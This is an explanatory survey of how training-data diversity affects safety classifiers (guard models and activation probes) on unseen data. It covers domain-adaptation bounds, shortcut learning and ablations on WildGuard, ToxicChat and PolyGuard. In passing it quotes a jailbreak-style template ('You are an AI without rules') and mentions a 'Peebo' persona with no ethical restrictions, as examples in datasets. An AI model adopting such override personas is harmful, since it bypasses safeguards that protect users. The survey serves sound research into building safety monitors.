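# Training data diversity and how well safety classifiers work on unseen data

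## Safety classifiers, their training data and unseen distributions

A safety classifier is a model that labels a piece of text or an image as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots use classifiers to catch harmful requests before they reach the chatbot, harmful answers before they reach the user, or both. When the classifier flags something, the system can show a refusal instead of the answer. Researchers also run classifiers on stored conversations to measure how often a chatbot complies with requests it should refuse.

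A safety classifier has to work on conversations that were not in its training data. Many developers believe that varied training data helps with this, especially when it combines real user conversations with examples that were machine-translated or written by a language model. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), for instance, describes a classifier for 17 languages built on that premise. Testing the belief means asking which kind of variety helps, on which kind of unfamiliar text, and by how much, and whether a classifier that catches more harm on such text also raises more false alarms.

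### Prompts, responses and two kinds of classifier

Classifying prompts is a different task from classifying responses. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that tells him to go to the zoo and steal one. Only the answer is unsafe, so a classifier that checks just the prompt has nothing to flag. When a chatbot refuses a harmful request, the prompt is unsafe but the response is safe. A classifier's good score on prompts is therefore weak evidence of how well it classifies responses.

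In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a guard model (a language model fine-tuned as a safety classifier) based on the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. It takes as input an instruction, a list of harm categories with descriptions, and the conversation. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", followed on a second line by the codes of any violated categories, and the probability of the first word serves as a score. Meta's in-house red team, experts who try to make models misbehave, labelled 13,997 prompts and responses for Llama Guard, and Meta used three quarters of them for training.

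A probe is far smaller. As a chatbot processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, the activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one), and a probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as its input. In the simplest version, one of the baselines that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, start from, the probe multiplies the activations x of each token by a learned set of weights w and averages over the n tokens:

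score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

If the score exceeds a threshold, the probe flags the text. The linear probe in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) has 5,377 parameters, compared with about eight billion for Llama Guard 3. The probe also adds very little running time because the chatbot computes its activations anyway. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports 4 milliseconds for the probe and 50 to 90 for guard models. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind also build cascades, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a full language model handles only those with middling scores.

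Unlike a probe, a guard model doesn't need access to the internals of the model it monitors, as *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) points out, so an outsider can run one on the text of any chatbot.

### Natural, synthetic and translated data

Natural data are conversations between real users and a chatbot that were not written for training or testing. One visitor to a public chatbot site asked, "Can you explain gravity to a 10-year-old with a simple example". Synthetic data are examples that a language model wrote, often following researchers' instructions. GPT-4 wrote "What is the social security number for Captain Ahab from Moby Dick?" when researchers wanted harmless requests that look like invasions of privacy. Translated data are existing examples that a machine translated into another language, usually keeping the original label. "¿Cuál es el número de la seguridad social del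 capitán Ahab de Moby Dick?" would be labeled safe in a training set because the English question was safe.

Two public collections of natural data appear repeatedly in the literature. To build *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to share the transcripts. Between April 2023 and May 2024, they gathered 1,039,785 conversations in 68 languages from about 205,000 IP addresses. For *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected one million conversations with 25 models between April and August 2023, on a website where visitors could chat with one model or compare two side by side.

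WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M differ considerably. English makes up 53% of the turns in WildChat and 78% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the average user message is about four times as long in WildChat. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing both datasets, shows a cluster of prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. These natural conversations are also not quite ordinary use. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) notes that the LMSYS conversations are evaluation sessions, in which people came to probe and compare models. Zheng and colleagues also found groups of near-identical messages in the LMSYS data, which scripts may have submitted in batches. WildChat has a larger successor that runs to July 2025, but its daily traffic spikes so sharply towards the end that *Adopt ≠ Adapt*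 (2026) uses only the conversations from before September 2024.

Natural conversations also arrive without safety labels, and when there are a million of them, another classifier usually does the labeling. Zhao and colleagues ran two tools over WildChat, OpenAI's Moderation API and the open-source Detoxify. Moderation flagged 6.05% of user turns and Detoxify flagged 8.12%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. The researchers checked by hand the turns that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic. A "safe" label on a natural conversation may therefore mean only that one particular tool did not flag it.

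*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents WildGuardMix, a set of about 92,000 labelled items built to train and test a new guard model. About 87% of the 86,759 training items are synthetic. Another 11% come from earlier safety datasets written by human annotators, and 2% (1,888 prompts) come from real users, through WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The researchers acknowledge that the synthetic items may not match what people actually type and that the real prompts are too few to cover every situation.

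HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, fits none of the three kinds. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to chat with the company's models. In one version of the task, workers asked for help and picked the better of two replies at each step. In the other, they tried to draw out harmful replies and picked the worse one. This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness. The workers wrote the prompts themselves, but they did so for a study and under instructions. The labels record preferences between two replies, so anyone who wants "safe" and "unsafe" labels has to derive them.

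The datasets also overlap. The human-written part of WildGuardMix comes largely from HH-RLHF and a related Anthropic set, so a classifier trained on WildGuardMix has already been trained on a little of the other three.

### What "diverse" can mean

A training set can be diverse in its sources, languages, harm categories, formats or time periods, and a set that is diverse in one respect can be narrow in another. HH-RLHF is large, but roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of it. WildChat covers 68 languages, but 88.5% of the user turns that OpenAI's moderation tool flags in it are flagged for sexual content. WildGuardMix has harmful prompts in 13 categories, from copyright violations to cyberattacks, but is only in English.

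Format includes length, number of turns and disguise. WildGuardMix pairs plain requests with "adversarial" versions, which wrap a request in a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's refusals. Varied formats matter partly because a classifier can learn a shortcut, a feature that goes with the label in training but has nothing to do with harm, such as the layout of one dataset. Datasets also differ in the period they cover. LMSYS-Chat-1M covers five months of 2023, so a classifier trained on it alone has not been trained on later slang or jailbreaks.

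A study usually varies only one or two aspects of the training data on purpose. Translating a dataset adds languages but doesn't change its topics or mix of harms, so a gain from translation is no evidence that more harm categories would help. Adding WildChat to a synthetic English dataset changes the source, languages, formats and mix of harms all at once, so if the classifier improves, it is difficult to tell which change was responsible.

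### Distribution shift

Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same source and by the same process as the training data. Inan and colleagues split their labelled set at random, so the quarter they held back contained texts that were new to Llama Guard but of the same kind as its training data. Out-of-distribution data come from a source, topic, language, format or period that the training data did not cover. Distribution shift is the difference between the distributions of the training and test data. It has three kinds, which are easier to distinguish if x stands for a text and y for its correct label.

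The distribution of inputs, P(x), can change while the rule that links a text to its label stays the same. Kramár and colleagues train probes on short prompts and test them on both short and long ones. A request for help with a cyberattack is just as harmful in the middle of a long document, but a few harmful lines barely change an average over all tokens, like the one in the formula above.

The share of unsafe items, P(y), can differ between datasets and change over time. About 44% of the prompts in the WildGuardMix test set are harmful, whereas OpenAI's moderation tool flags 6% of user turns in WildChat. The proportion of toxic chatbot turns in WildChat fell sharply after June 2023, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to OpenAI's 27 June model update.

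The labeling standard, P(y | x), can also change, so that the same text gets a different label. Llama Guard has a category for guns and illegal weapons; Perspective API, an older tool for moderating online comments, has none. Inan and colleagues add that two developers could agree on every category and still set different thresholds for what counts as "unsafe". A classifier that applies one policy correctly is then marked wrong wherever the other policy gives a different label.

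A move from one dataset to another often brings all of these changes at once.

### Measuring a classifier

Recall is the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of safe items that it wrongly flags. Precision looks at the matter from the side of the flags: it is the share of flagged items that are in fact unsafe. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it is high only when both are:

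F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate screens 10,000 conversations, 100 of them unsafe, it catches 90 of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 safe ones. Since 90 of its 189 flags are correct, its precision is about 48%, and its F1 is 62%. If recall falls to 39% on new data while the false positive rate stays at 1%, the classifier catches only 39 unsafe conversations and still raises 99 false alarms. Precision drops to about 28% and F1 to 33%, and the classifier misses 61 unsafe conversations, up from 10.

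Precision and F1 also depend on how common unsafe content is. Suppose the original classifier, with its recall of 90% and false positive rate of 1%, is run on 10,000 items of which 4,400 are unsafe, roughly the share in the WildGuardMix test set. It catches 3,960 of the unsafe items and wrongly flags 56 safe ones, for a precision of nearly 99% and an F1 of 94%. The same classifier can therefore have an F1 of 94% on a benchmark and 62% in use, even if its recall and false positive rate are the same in both.

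Scoring by recall alone favors models that flag more. A classifier that flags everything has a recall of 100%, but in the example above it would also raise 9,900 false alarms. A benchmark made up only of unsafe items, such as one that Kumar and colleagues score by recall, cannot measure false alarms.

Most classifiers give each item a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold can raise recall and the false positive rate but never reduce them, so two recall figures are comparable only at a similar false positive rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) handles this by setting every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat before comparing how many attacks get through. AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random unsafe item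 gets a higher score than a random safe one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

A deployed classifier needs a threshold, usually one that allows very few false positives. AUC can look tolerable even when recall at that threshold is very low. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports both metrics for ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google. When the safe prompts were everyday instructions, AUC was 0.99 and recall at a 1% false positive rate was between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the source of the harmful prompts. When the safe prompts merely sounded dangerous, AUC fell to between 0.76 and 0.86, and recall to between 0.15 and 0.31.

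## Theory: when varied training data should help and when it should not

Learning theory identifies conditions under which added data should help a classifier work on unfamiliar text, but no theorem guarantees that more varied training data will do so. The usual starting point is an error bound that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) prove in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider a classifier that learns from labelled examples in one domain, the source, and is then used in another, the target. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on existing users' mail and then used for a new user, whose mail is different.

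### The domain adaptation bound

A domain is a distribution of inputs together with a rule for labelling them. Let h be one classifier from a class H, for example all linear probes on one layer of a chatbot. Its error, ε, is the share of items that it labels wrongly. For every h in H,

ε(target) ≤ ε(source) + ½ d(source, target) + C

The full theorem has one more term, for estimating d from a limited sample, which shrinks as the sample grows.

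The source error is what a developer measures on a random held-out part of the training data.

Half of the divergence, d, is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on source text and how often they disagree on target text. Suppose two probes in H disagree on 1% of short English prompts but on 30% of long Korean documents. Half of d is then at least 29 percentage points. One of the probes is wrong wherever they disagree, and the English data gives almost no reason to prefer either.

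C is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can reach. Suppose a trained classifier has a source error of 2%, half the divergence is 10 percentage points, and the classifier that reaches this minimum errs on 1% of the source and 2% of the target. The bound then guarantees a target error of at most 15%, though the true error may be far lower.

A developer can estimate the divergence without any safety labels by training a classifier to tell source texts, marked 0, from target texts, marked 1. If it does no better than chance, the two domains look alike to classifiers of that kind. Ben-David and colleagues tried this on Amazon reviews, where the task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones and the target was reviews of clothing. Sources that were easier to distinguish from the target also produced classifiers that made more errors on it. The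 bound is useful mainly for the quantities it contains, because the limit it puts on error is too loose. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above ½, so the bound allowed more errors than random guessing would make. A guard model with billions of parameters belongs to a much richer class, with more pairs of classifiers that could disagree, so its bound would be looser still.

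### What a new source changes

With several training sources, the divergence term in the bound measures how far their mixture is from the target, so a new source lowers it if it brings the mixture closer. Suppose half of a company's traffic is short chat and half is long documents. Training data from either source alone is far from that traffic, but an even mixture of the two can match it exactly. Adding forum posts as a third source would move the mixture away from the traffic again. The forum posts could still help by enlarging the training set, but being different from the other sources does not in itself improve the bound.

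Ben-David and colleagues also ask how much weight to give source data once some labelled target data is available. For a linear classifier with 1,600 word features, and a distance between domains close to what they measured on the reviews, the bound is lowest when training ignores the source data once there are more than about 3,130 labelled target examples. This is true even if the source data is unlimited. The threshold is the complexity of the classifier divided by the square of the distance, so a linear probe with 5,377 parameters would reach it at roughly 10,500 examples for the same distance. This suggests that a developer with enough labelled conversations from its own product has little to gain from public datasets, as long as the product's traffic doesn't change. The exact figures are unreliable because they come from minimizing a loose bound.

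Adding more data cannot reduce C. Suppose two sources contain the same kinds of text but give opposite labels to 20% of them, because one policy treats questions about buying guns as unsafe and the other allows them. A classifier that gives one answer per text must get each of those texts wrong under one of the policies, so C is at least 20%. The second source might still teach the classifier something about the other 80%, but its labels on the disputed texts are wrong for a developer who follows the first policy. Relabelling would solve this. A guard model that takes the policy as part of its input, such as Llama Guard, could also solve it, at least in principle, because the same text under two policies then counts as two different inputs. A probe that sees only the conversation cannot make that distinction.

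### Shortcuts

The bound covers every classifier in H but does not determine which one training will produce. Often several rules fit the training data equally well, and some of them are shortcuts. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as rules that do well in-distribution but fail on data from elsewhere. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so it easily classified new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when position no longer indicated the shape.

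A training set for a safety classifier can have the same flaw. Suppose all 1,000 malicious prompts come from one source, which wraps every request in a fixed template ("You are an AI without rules. Answer the following:"), and all 1,000 benign texts are emails. The rule "template means malicious" is then always right on this dataset. A classifier that learns it will score perfectly on a random held-out split, but it will flag every harmless request that uses the template and miss every malicious email without it.

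If the developer adds 1,000 benign prompts in the same template, the rule is right on 2,000 of 3,000 items, or 67%. A classifier that never flags anything does equally well, and no rule based on format alone does better. If the developer instead adds 1,000 malicious prompts from a source with another format, such as forum posts, the old rule also drops to 67% because it misses all the new prompts. But the rule "anything that isn't an email is malicious" is right on all 3,000 items, so the classifier can still predict the label from the source.

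| Training set | Malicious | Benign | Best accuracy from format alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template attacks and emails | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| The same, plus 1,000 benign prompts in the template | 1,000 | 2,000 | 67% |
| The same, plus 1,000 malicious forum posts instead | 2,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| The same, plus 1,000 benign prompts in the template and 1,000 malicious emails | 2,000 | 2,000 | 50% |

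The set with forum posts has three formats, the most of the four sets, but the shortcut still works on it. Variety helps when it breaks a false correlation, and the amount of variety is a poor guide to whether it does. The number of examples that break the correlation also matters. With only 100 benign prompts in the template, the rule is still right on 2,000 of 2,100 items, about 95%, so a classifier loses little by relying on it. Adding 10,000 benign emails instead would leave the rule right on 100% of items.

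Shortcuts increase the bound's divergence term, d, because rules that agree on the training data can disagree on the target. The template rule and a rule that recognizes harm agree on all 2,000 original items but disagree on every malicious email in the target. C can still be tiny, because a classifier that recognizes harm would do well on both domains. Real collections resemble this example. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured shortcuts of this kind across public prompt-attack datasets, most of which are entirely malicious or entirely benign.

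Even the last row of the table does not prove that a classifier has learned to recognize harm. The benign prompts might be shorter or more polite than the malicious ones, and the classifier could then use length or tone to tell them apart, as it did with the template. Geirhos and colleagues argue that even varied datasets many times larger still contain plenty of such shortcuts.

### Earlier experiments on mixing image sources

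Before 2025, image researchers had already tested whether combining data sources makes a model more robust. Much of this work was on CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns from captioned pictures and loses less accuracy than older models when the pictures change, for example from photographs to sketches. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes this robustness mainly to the choice of training data, after its experiments ruled out the size of the training set, the use of captions and the loss function.

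The choice of training data matters, but more sources are not necessarily better. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six collections, including Flickr photos, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. They measured robustness by comparing accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, with accuracy on four variants of it. No collection was best on all four. Shutterstock was best for sketches, and Reddit was best for objects in unusual positions.

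Nguyen and colleagues mixed their two largest image collections, Flickr and the web-crawled LAION, taking 7.5 million images from each. A model trained on the mixture was more robust than one trained on 15 million images from the worse collection and less robust than one trained on 15 million from the better. Changing the proportions moved robustness smoothly between these two levels, and training on all 30 million images still gave an intermediate result. They also prove that robustness falls in between in a simple linear model, where training on a mixture yields roughly the weighted average of the classifiers trained on each source alone.

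So mixing averaged the robustness of the sources, which left the mixture less robust than the best source alone. A developer who doesn't know which shift to expect can't pick the best source for it, though, and a mixture can still be useful then because it protects against picking the worst.

Adding training data that resembles the test data can still make a model less accurate for some groups. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to detect diseases in chest X-rays from one hospital dataset, added a second, and tested on both. The added scans made the training data more like the test data. Even so, worst-group accuracy, the lowest of four accuracies (for sick and healthy patients at each hospital), fell in 47 of 108 settings, or 43%. When the researchers held the number of training scans constant, it fell in 51%.

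Performance probably fell because the models learned to use the hospital a scan came from as a shortcut to the diagnosis. This shortcut becomes useful when a model trains on two datasets with different rates of disease. Hospitals are also easy to recognize, since a network could tell one pair of datasets from the other pair almost perfectly from a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. In 37 of the 47 settings where performance fell, accuracy rose for groups where predicting from the hospital would give the right diagnosis and fell for groups where it would give the wrong one.

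Compton and colleagues then removed healthy scans from one dataset until disease was equally common in both. This improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45 of the 47 settings, but the model beat one trained on a single hospital's data in only 33 of those. Balancing made results worse in 26 of the 61 settings where the second dataset had helped, probably because it threw away data.

Natural conversations could create the same problem for a safety classifier. Suppose a developer has 10,000 synthetic prompts, half of them unsafe, and adds 10,000 natural ones, of which 6% are unsafe (about the share flagged in WildChat). A classifier that learns this difference will give lower harm scores to prompts that look like real chat. It will raise fewer false alarms on those prompts but miss more of the harmful ones. Its overall accuracy might still improve, since most real traffic is safe.

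### A bound for mixed real and synthetic data

The bound of Ben-David and colleagues treats synthetic data like any other source. Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real Data*, study it separately, and ask how much of it a developer should use. Their training loss is a weighted average:

loss = (1 − λ) × average loss on N real examples + λ × expected loss on synthetic data

The model trains only on real data at λ = 0 and only on synthetic data at λ = 1. With N real and M synthetic examples, λ is roughly M / (N + M).

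The synthetic part acts as a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that stops a model from fitting the quirks of a small training set. A common regulariser pulls the model's parameters towards zero. Here the pull is towards whatever classifier would do well on the synthetic data. As λ grows, replacing any single real example changes the trained model less, and this stability is what the proof uses. The resulting bound, up to constant factors, is

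expected loss ≲ R* + λ·ξ·W + (1 − λ)·L^(2k/(k+2))·Δ^(2/(k+2))

R* is the lowest loss that any allowed classifier reaches on real data. W is the Wasserstein distance between real and synthetic data, which is roughly how far the synthetic examples would have to move to match the real ones. ξ is a scaling factor, L limits how quickly a classifier's output can change with its input, and k is the effective dimension of the real data. Δ is the sum of three terms proportional to R*/λ, 1/(λN) and W.

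As λ rises, the mismatch term, λ·ξ·W, grows, while the last term, the error from having few real examples, shrinks. Expected loss therefore follows a U shape. If the synthetic data matched the real data perfectly, W would be zero and the best λ would be 1. The bound is a better guide to this shape than to magnitudes. With an effective dimension of 100, for example, halving Δ lowers the last term by little more than 1%.

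The proof needs several assumptions, and guard models meet few of them cleanly:

- Real and synthetic examples share one loss function, so the same text must have the same correct label in both. Synthetic prompts often get their label from the instruction that produced them ("write a harmful request"), and natural ones from a moderation tool or a human annotator, so the labels can easily conflict.
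- Training finds the exact minimum of the mixed loss. Fine-tuning a model with billions of parameters for a few passes comes with no such guarantee. A linear probe with a standard loss comes much closer.
- The classifier's output changes only gradually with its input. One word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one, so for text L may have to be very large.
- The loss is smooth and strongly convex in the classifier's output, which means that its curvature is limited and never fades to nothing. Shidani and colleagues count cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, among those that qualify, but its curvature vanishes as a classifier becomes very confident, so it qualifies only while scores stay within limits.
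- The synthetic data is unlimited, and N is large enough and R* and W small enough, by thresholds for which the theorem gives no numbers.

The bound applies to guard models only by analogy, and the direct evidence for it comes from images. With 100 real brain scans, Shidani and colleagues varied the ratio of synthetic to real data from 0.25 to 8. As the ratio increased, validation loss fell and then rose, and this U shape became sharper when they made the synthetic scans noisier. Adding real scans kept lowering the loss. They suggest using up to about twice as much synthetic as real data, but their formula for the best ratio is sensitive to how pixel values are scaled. It gave 1.958 for raw pixel values, close to the observed best of 2, but 0.12 after a routine rescaling of the same images. These results therefore don't justify using a ratio of 2 for text.

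A second version of the theorem covers the case where the target differs from the real training data. It adds a penalty for each dataset's distance from the target, weighted by λ for the synthetic data and 1 − λ for the real data, so synthetic data should get more weight if it is the closer of the two. In the experiment that tested this case, the real training scans came from one imaging contractor and the test scans from another. Synthetic scans helped greatly when they closely resembled the second contractor's, but adding noisy ones worked less well than adding more real scans from the first. However, the generator had learned from the second contractor's scans, and a developer facing unknown users has no such generator. Natural conversations are probably closer than synthetic ones to next month's ordinary traffic, but a synthetic imitation may be closer than any natural conversation to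 a kind of attack that nobody has yet tried on a public chatbot.

### Predictions

Experiments on safety classifiers can check several consequences of all this.

- A new source should help most on test sets that resemble it. Gains of similar size on every test set, including those unlike anything in training, would count against the theory. An average over many benchmarks can't distinguish the two outcomes.
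- More examples from the same sources, with the same labels, should raise scores on held-out data from those sources without closing the gap to unseen ones.
- Benign examples in the format of the attacks should cut false positives in that format by more than an equal number of attacks in a new format.
- Natural conversations that are nearly all safe should lower both the false positive rate and recall at a fixed threshold. If AUC stays flat, the classifier has become more reluctant to flag, and no better at ranking.
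- Mixing sources with conflicting policies should hurt, and relabelling them under one policy should undo the damage.
- As the synthetic share grows, error on real conversations should fall and then rise, and the turn should come earlier the less the synthetic text resembles what users write.

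## Ablation experiments: adding and removing natural conversations

In an ablation, researchers retrain a classifier without one part of its training data and measure the change in performance. Several groups have done this with natural conversations, and all found that including them raises scores on benchmarks made from real chatbot conversations. The evidence that they help on other kinds of text is much weaker.

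### Older detectors on chatbot conversations

Early toxicity detectors were trained mostly on social media. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested them on a dataset of the same name, which contains 10,166 messages sampled from those that visitors typed into a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna in March and April 2023. Each is the first message of a conversation. Perspective API identified many of the clearly harmless messages, and four researchers labelled the rest. About 7% of all messages were toxic. The researchers labelled jailbreaks separately, including one that asked the chatbot to play "Peebo", a made-up bot with no ethical restrictions.

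Existing tools did badly on the messages the researchers had labelled. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 11.7% of the toxic ones, and Perspective API caught 2.7%. HateBERT, a detector trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, caught 77%, but 94% of its flags were wrong.

Lin and colleagues then trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on six older datasets, separately and then combined. They trained each version five times and averaged the results.

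| Training data | F1 on ToxicChat | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| Hate speech on Twitter | 18.6 | 7.9% |
| Jigsaw (online comments) | 28.4 | 4.7% |
| ToxiGen (written by GPT-3) | 30.5 | 80.0% |
| RealToxicityPrompts (web text) | 47.7 | 37.7% |
| ConvAbuse (conversations with three older chatbots) | 51.6 | 32.3% |
| All six combined | 42.7 | 5.1% |
| ToxicChat | 72.1 | 83.5% |

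Combining all six datasets gave a lower F1 than using either of the two best alone. Nguyen and colleagues found much the same when they mixed image collections. Although the combination was the most varied of the older training sets, it did far worse on jailbreaks than the average of the six individual datasets. The model trained on it caught only 5% of jailbreaks, compared with 80% for the model trained on ToxiGen alone, though only a fifth of the ToxiGen model's flags were correct.

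Training on half of ToxicChat and testing on the other half gave by far the best F1, so the older datasets were clearly a poor substitute for real chatbot messages. But this result measures only in-distribution performance, so it doesn't show whether messages from one chatbot help a classifier on a different kind of text. Training on ConvAbuse comes closest to testing that, and it gave the highest F1 among the older datasets. However, its F1 varied so much across five runs (a standard deviation of 8 points) that its lead over RealToxicityPrompts is weak evidence of a real difference.

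### Removing 1,888 natural prompts from WildGuard

Rao and colleagues trained the guard model WildGuard on WildGuardMix. The training set included 1,888 natural prompts, half of which OpenAI's moderation tool had labelled as harmful. In an ablation, the researchers retrained WildGuard without these prompts, and then without each of three other components. The scores below are for classifying prompts.

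| Component removed | Items removed | Average F1, five public benchmarks | F1, WildGuardMix test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 86.1 | 88.9 |
| Natural prompts | 1,888 | 83.9 | 88.7 |
| Human-written prompts | 9,491 | 84.8 | 86.8 |
| Synthetic direct requests | over 31,000 | 83.6 | 89.8 |
| Synthetic adversarial requests | over 40,000 | 84.6 | 84.4 |

The natural prompts make up only 2% of the training set, but removing them lowered the public average by 2.2 points. Removing more than 31,000 synthetic direct requests lowered it by 2.5 points, a far smaller drop per item removed.

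Nearly all of that benefit was on ToxicChat, where F1 fell by 10.3 points without the natural prompts. The average over five benchmarks fell by 2.2 points, which is 11 points in total, so the other four together lost only about 0.7. On the WildGuardMix test set, which contains no natural conversations, the score for prompts barely changed and the score for responses rose from 75.4 to 76.5. These results match the theory's prediction that a new source helps most on test data that resembles it.

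A fall in F1 can mean more missed harm or more false alarms, and this ablation doesn't separate the two. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the released WildGuard on ToxicChat and found a recall of 91% and a false positive rate of 10%. From that starting point, a loss of 10.3 points of F1 could mean that recall dropped to about 72%, in which case the natural prompts had helped WildGuard detect harm it would otherwise miss. It could equally mean that recall stayed the same and the false positive rate rose to about 16%, in which case they had helped it avoid flagging harmless chat.

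### What PolyGuard trained on

PolyGuard, by Kumar and colleagues, tests the same idea on a much larger scale, with a training set of 1.91 million items. About 1.47 million are WildGuardMix's training items, in English and machine-translated into 16 other languages. The other 0.43 million are natural conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o each assigned harm categories to the English version of WildGuardMix. Where they disagreed, Llama 3.1 405B decided, and the dataset's original labels also counted. Llama 3.1 leaned towards finding violations, so the final labels contain more of them. Each translation kept the label of its English original. GPT-4o alone labelled the natural conversations, because Llama Guard 3 performs poorly on multilingual text.

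Non-violent crimes and hate are the most common harm categories in WildGuardMix, while sex crimes and sexual content are the most common in the natural conversations. Adding these conversations therefore changes the source, labelling, mix of harms and amount of data at once.

To check the translations and labels, Kumar and colleagues hired 191 people through the recruitment site Prolific. They drew 50 items for each of the 16 languages, and three people judged each item. The annotators rated the translation's quality from 0 to 100 and labelled both the English text and its translation as harmful or safe. The average rating was 81.15.

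Annotators often disagreed about whether a text was harmful. Kumar and colleagues report an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 for both the English texts and the translations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. (The alphas they list for each language average slightly lower, about 0.41, and the quality ratings average about 80.8.) But translation rarely changed the majority label, with agreement of 0.94 between the English texts and their translations.

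Small differences between classifiers are hard to interpret when the labels are this uncertain. If three people can't agree on a prompt, a classifier may score a point higher just because its training labels came from a similar judge. The check also left out the natural conversations, because it covered only texts with an English original and a translation.

### Translated, natural and mixed training compared

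Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned three base models: Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, Ministral with 8 billion, and another Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion. They trained each on the translated part alone, the natural part alone, and both together. Then they tested the nine resulting classifiers on three groups of data.

PolyGuard's own test set is the WildGuardMix test set in 17 languages. The score is the mean of seven measures. Three are F1 scores, for harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals, and four measure how well the predicted harm categories match the correct ones.

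The multilingual group has four datasets in English and other languages, and its score is average F1. The Patronus AI group has eight toxicity and safety datasets that the company Patronus AI had used to test Llama Guard 3. Its score is average recall on unsafe items.

| Base model | Training data | PolyGuard's own test set | Multilingual group | Patronus AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Translated | 84.95 | 74.56 | 79.79 |
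| | Natural | 64.69 | 74.63 | 82.26 |
| | Both | 83.79 | 74.88 | 81.27 |
| Ministral 8B | Translated | 84.32 | 73.86 | 77.07 |
| | Natural | 63.11 | 75.35 | 85.76 |
| | Both | 83.44 | 73.87 | 77.29 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Translated | 82.22 | 69.99 | 74.84 |
| | Natural | 59.40 | 65.08 | 72.21 |
| | Both | 80.06 | 70.35 | 78.82 |

Subtracting the translated-only scores from the mixed ones gives the effect of adding natural data.

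| Base model | PolyGuard's own test set | Multilingual group | Patronus AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.16 | +0.32 | +1.48 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.88 | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −2.16 | +0.36 | +3.98 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the mixture makes models more robust, and it clearly does compared with natural data alone. The natural-only classifiers scored between 59 and 65 on PolyGuard's own test set, about 20 points below the mixed ones. Some of that gap may come from the different labelling and from the measures for refusals and categories, but it is too wide to dismiss. A classifier trained only on natural conversations would do badly on the direct and adversarial requests in WildGuardMix.

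The evidence that the mixture beats translated data alone is weaker, but all six differences on the outside groups favor the mixture. The mixture is also more robust for all three base models if robustness is measured by the worst score, since both kinds of training do worst on the multilingual group. The smallest model gives the strongest evidence. Its mixed version beat both the translated-only and natural-only versions on both outside groups, so mixing did more than average the strengths of the two sources. A small model may gain more from extra examples because it starts with less knowledge.

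But most of the gains are tiny. On the multilingual group, none exceeds 0.36 points, and on PolyGuard's own test set all three models do worse. A plain average over the three groups rises by 0.2 points for the larger Qwen2.5 and 0.7 for the smaller one, and falls by 0.2 for Ministral.

Kumar and colleagues ran each evaluation only once, so their results don't include an estimate of chance variation. Choi and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how large it might be. They trained their guard model, also built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, three times with different random seeds. Its average F1 for prompts on public benchmarks was 85.7, 85.0 and 85.4, and its F1 for responses in their own test set ranged from 91.4 to 93.3. If PolyGuard varies as much, its gains on the multilingual group could easily be due to chance. The small model's gain of 3.98 probably isn't, though a smaller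 model may vary more.

That largest gain is on the group scored only on recall, which ignores false alarms. The natural data may have helped the small model recognise more harm, or only made it more likely to flag any text. Measuring false alarms on safe text from the same eight sources would show which.

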